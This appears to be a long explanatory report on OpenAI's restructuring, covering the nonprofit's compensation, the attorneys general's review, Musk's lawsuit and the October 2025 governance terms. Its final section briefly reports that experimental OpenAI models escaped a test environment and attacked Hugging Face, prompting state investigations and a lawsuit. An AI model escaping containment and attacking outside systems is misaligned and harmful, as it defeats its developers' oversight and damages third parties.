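OpenAI was short of cash and proposed to pay in shares, which the nonprofit might have been unable to sell for years. Wiblin argued that this could defeat the nonprofit's purpose, because money for AI safety would be most useful before AGI arrived. He suggested a right to sell about 10% of the shares each year. Chan Loui favored a mixture of cash and shares, including some voting shares so that the nonprofit could still advocate for its original purpose. OpenAI did not mention cash or resale restrictions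 in its December post, and either could have changed the value of the payment by billions of dollars.

### Whether another charity should have received the money

Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give the payment to a new charity completely separate from OpenAI. Its later *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake.

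The coalition petition of April 9, 2025 similarly asked California's attorney general for a full accounting of everything the nonprofit had received, spent and developed, and for a valuation that included its right to direct OpenAI. It also asked that the assets then go to charities with independent boards and a record of relevant work. The signatories included the heads of the San Francisco Foundation and The California Endowment.

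Their model was the health conversions of the 1990s. In one of them, Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit insurer, had moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary, as OpenAI did in 2019. According to The Markup, it later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. The case shows that billions of dollars in shares can go to other charities instead of staying with the old organization. But Chan Loui said that her colleague Jill Horwitz, an expert on these conversions, believed that a couple of the resulting foundations should have received much more.

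A separate charity would have solved the problem of who spends the money. It would have helped secure a fair price only if regulators had set it up before the negotiations and let it do the bargaining. Otherwise, the same parties with conflicts of interest would have set the amount, and the independent charity would have had to accept it.

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on May 15, 2025. They wrote that the nonprofit had received fair market value for the assets it transferred in 2019, based on an independent valuation that its board had requested. They also cited the limits of the health statutes and the example of Mozilla.

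Because the letter defended the revised plan, its arguments give little support to the December one. If the 2019 exchange was fair, the nonprofit was fully compensated for its early research and other assets, but it would still be owed a fair price for giving up, years later, the rights it got in return. The lawyers themselves described its capped and residual stakes as its principal charitable assets. If so, a fair price under the December plan had to include payment for the residual interest, however hard that was to value.

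### The stake agreed in October 2025

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, with the nonprofit still in control. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's 26% stake in the PBC at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27%, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) put at $135 billion. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

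The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit gets extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of extra shares grows with the price. If the number of shares in the PBC stayed the same, a tenfold rise would make the company worth more than $5 trillion. Like the residual interest, the warrant rewards the nonprofit if the company is extremely successful. But the residual interest entitled the nonprofit to all profit above the caps, while the warrant gives it a larger share of a company whose other owners also keep gaining.

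OpenAI said that the nonprofit's board took advice from independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. All but one of those directors also joined the PBC's board.

A new tax filing in December 2026 listed the nonprofit's holdings at about $167 billion, making it the largest American charity by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the filing, divides the total as of December 31, 2025 into $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant. The nonprofit had begun 2025 with about $14 million on hand. Much of its new wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted of the earlier $130 billion figure, and it made about $41 million in grants in 2025.

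These sums do not show that the nonprofit would have been paid fairly under the December 2024 plan. OpenAI had not named a price then, and the October 2025 terms followed months of talks with two attorneys general. The nonprofit also kept control under those terms, so the 26% stake and the warrant paid only for its claims on profit. Under the December plan, it would also have been owed payment for control. A 20% control premium on a $500 billion company would have been worth another $100 billion.

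The growth in OpenAI's value doesn't show that the nonprofit was paid fairly either. A court judges a price by what the parties could have known when they agreed to it, and an underpaid shareholder's stake also gains value when the company grows. Suppose a fair exchange would have given the nonprofit 40% of the PBC, again an invented figure, and it accepted 26%. At a valuation of $500 billion, it would own $130 billion in shares, $70 billion less than its fair share.

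## Who could stop the plan, and why it was withdrawn

A charity's directors can neglect its purpose or sell its assets for too little without consequence unless someone has standing, the right to bring a particular claim in court. Very few people had standing to challenge OpenAI's plan.

### The two attorneys general

In October 2024 Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's lawyers and asked to review the terms of any restructuring before it took effect. She wrote that the nonprofit's beneficiaries had an interest in ensuring that charitable assets did not pass to private interests "without due consideration", according to Axios.

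Jennings had good reason to ask early, because a judge can stop a deal much more easily than unwind it after investors have paid for their shares. An objection alone would not have blocked the plan. If OpenAI had gone ahead anyway, she would have had to sue, as her predecessor Charles Oberly did over the Kirby foundation's share swap. But even a suit she might lose could have delayed the restructuring past the investors' deadline.

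On December 30, 2024, three days after OpenAI published the plan, Jennings filed a brief in Musk's federal case. She told the court she was reviewing whether the restructuring fitted the nonprofit's charitable purpose and whether its directors were meeting their duties, and that she would act if the answer was no. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she also hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal.

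California law lets the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervise out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there. He relied on that law in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement with OpenAI that ended his review. In October 2025 he said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would mean it began in spring 2024, months before OpenAI published a plan.

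Both officials could investigate, but it was unclear which state's law a court would apply. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation, in this case Delaware, to a corporation's internal affairs, including its directors' duties. But California's stricter rules on charitable assets might still have governed property held there. In the memorandum, OpenAI and Bonta agreed that Delaware law defines the directors' duties, that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California, and that a San Francisco court will hear disputes about the agreement. They did not say which state's law would decide whether the nonprofit could change its purpose, and they could leave that open because the nonprofit was by then keeping control.

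### Who could not sue

The nonprofit's intended beneficiaries are all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, anyone could take its directors to court. Judges leave most such cases to attorneys general, partly to protect charities from repeated lawsuits by people with no particular stake. OpenAI's employees may know far more than an attorney general about what the directors are doing, but their jobs don't give them the right to enforce the charity's purpose.

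People without standing can only try to persuade someone who has it, such as Bonta, who is free to ignore their requests. The former employees who signed the *Not For Private Gain* letter made such a request in April 2025. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, a coalition later asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

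Most donors are in no better position to stop the plan, because a gift belongs to the charity once they have made it. A donor who gave money on particular terms may have a claim, and Musk said his donations came with such terms.

California law also allows a charity's current members, directors and officers to sue over self-dealing if they bring the attorney general into the case. The attorney general can also authorize an outsider, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former member of the nonprofit, asked Bonta for that status. He had not replied by early March 2025, so their complaint named him as a defendant. Reuters reported that his office refused the request in April, saying it did not see how Musk's suit served the public interest. Bonta was still investigating the December plan, and the refusal did not mean that he approved of it.

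### What the judge decided in March 2025

Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have frozen the restructuring until a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied it on March 4, 2025. To get such an order, a plaintiff must show that they will probably win, that they will probably suffer irreparable harm without it, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that the order would serve the public interest. In federal courts in California, a strong showing on one of these points can partly make up for a weaker one on another.

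Musk's chances of winning depended on whether his donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust. He had no contract or gift agreement, so he relied on emails. In September 2017 he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless its leaders firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit, and Altman replied: "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" OpenAI presented evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. In an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge found the emails "highly suggestive" but called whether a trust existed a "toss-up".

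The judge thought the other considerations would favor Musk if there was a trust. She thought it would not be unfair to preserve OpenAI's structure for a short time, since Altman and Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that the public suffers "significant and irreparable harm" when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit. But Musk had weakened his case on this point by offering to buy all of OpenAI's assets three weeks earlier.

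Musk lost several of his other claims for lack of standing. He and Zilis could not sue over self-dealing, for example, because they were no longer members of the nonprofit. This makes the order easy to misread. Some commentators mistakenly concluded that he had lost this claim for the same reason, and that the attorneys general could win the same case because they plainly had standing.

The judge ruled that Musk had standing to bring the charitable-trust claim. "For purposes of this motion", she followed the newer view in American trust law, which allows a settlor, the person whose property creates a trust, to sue to enforce a charitable trust. The older view bars such suits. She also refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim for lack of standing. Musk lost because he had not shown that he could probably prove a trust existed.

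An attorney general could have challenged the plan without Musk's emails, because the nonprofit's founding certificate irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes. State officials can enforce that commitment regardless of what Altman promised Musk, so the judge's "toss-up" assessment does not apply to their chances of winning. They would instead have had to prove that giving up control betrayed the nonprofit's purpose or that the price was unfair, and the judge decided neither question.

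She did consider the matter urgent. The full case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028, so she offered to try the claim about the conversion in fall 2025, possibly along with related contract claims. A trial then would have come shortly before OpenAI's end-of-year funding deadline.

### The withdrawal

OpenAI (2025) announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control. The for-profit would still become a PBC with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit would own a large block of them. Altman told employees that this was "not a sale, but a change of structure to something simpler".

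In explaining the reversal, Altman and Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chair, both said the board had made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with the two attorneys general. In his letter, Altman also repeated the case for raising money, which he said might eventually run to trillions of dollars, but he did not explain why the board had previously thought nonprofit control was an obstacle to raising it.

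Jennings's office later said that OpenAI changed course after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. Both sides therefore agree that the attorneys general influenced the decision, so their influence is the best-supported explanation. Neither side has published the discussions, so outsiders cannot tell whether either official threatened to sue. The "civic leaders" could well include the foundation heads and labor leaders who had petitioned Bonta four weeks earlier. OpenAI did not mention Musk's case, although the prospect of an early trial gave it another reason to settle the question.

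Opponents reacted cautiously. In a letter later that month, Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new proposal "might be a step in the right direction" but needed more detail. Jill Horwitz doubted that the power to appoint directors would be enough to keep the business tied to the charitable purpose, according to Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025). Her colleague Ellen Aprill said that even the right rules depend on a board doing its duty, and that "money is very enticing".

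### The terms of October 2025

Jennings and Bonta negotiated with OpenAI for nearly six more months. On October 28, 2025, they announced that they would not object to the revised plan, in return for commitments missing from the December plan. The table gives the usual result under Delaware law for points that OpenAI left open in December 2024.

| | December plan | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
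| Appointing the PBC's directors | OpenAI did not say; normally a vote of all shareholders | The nonprofit alone |
| Removing them | OpenAI did not say; normally a vote of all shareholders | The nonprofit, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
| Safety and security decisions | PBC directors balance the mission against other interests | PBC directors may consider only the mission |
| Safety committee | OpenAI did not say | A nonprofit committee that can halt a release |
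| Attorneys general | Authority over the nonprofit, but not over the PBC's board | Authority over how the nonprofit uses its control, plus notice and regular meetings |

The nonprofit appoints directors through a special class of shares, Class N. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or let other shareholders vote on appointing directors. Other shareholders can help remove a director, but they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, according to Not For Private Gain. The group considered these powers a large improvement on the December plan but a "significant downgrade" from the 2019 structure. The nonprofit's board can also give up its Class N shares.

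In the earlier example of a profitable AI model that makes fraud easier, the October terms bar the PBC's directors from weighing the lost revenue against the danger, as long as the release counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit might conflict with the mission, such as those about lobbying.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in Musk's case that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up other models. The public does not know which models were delayed or why. OpenAI has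 not published the 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff.

Bonta also obtained continuing rights. Senior PBC executives must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's strategy committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the PBC or a material reduction in the rights of its special shares. He can hire experts to review such a proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Jennings gets advance notice of significant governance changes. These notice rights don't include a veto, so either official might still have to go to court to stop a change. Bonta's promise not to object is conditional on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information.

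The most serious objection to these terms is that the two boards were almost identical, so every nonprofit director except Kolter was responsible for supervising a board they also sat on. Not For Private Gain warned that if these directors put the PBC first, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove PBC directors would be "effectively meaningless".

Overlapping boards cause little trouble when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, because the two usually have the same interests. But OpenAI's nonprofit owns about a quarter of the PBC, and the other owners invested to make money. A director who sits on both boards must put the mission first in one role and balance it against profit in much of the other. The attorneys general required at least one more director who sits only on the nonprofit's board within a year, and Bonta's agreement also requires annual training for anyone on both boards.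 These measures may help directors recognize a conflict, but they leave most of the nonprofit's board with duties to both organizations.

### The verdict and oversight since

Musk's case went to trial in 2026, long after OpenAI had dropped the plan he had tried to block. He had sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). On May 18 the jury found that he had brought his claims too late. It therefore did not decide whether his gifts had created a charitable trust or whether OpenAI had broken one, and a successful appeal on timing would not settle those questions either. The verdict also did not limit the attorneys general, whose power to protect charitable assets does not depend on when a donor sues.

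Oversight since then has centered on safety. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that experimental AI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and safety committee. He has no vote on the PBC's board, so his appointment reduces the overlap between the two boards and gives the nonprofit the second separate director that Delaware required. Whether he meets California's requirement is less clear, because it calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, which could mean someone already on it in October 2025. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. Bonta sued the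 nonprofit and the PBC in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, endangering the public through careless testing and withholding information he had subpoenaed. He sued under unfair-competition and nuisance law, which apply to businesses generally, so he does not have to prove that the nonprofit's directors betrayed its charitable purpose.
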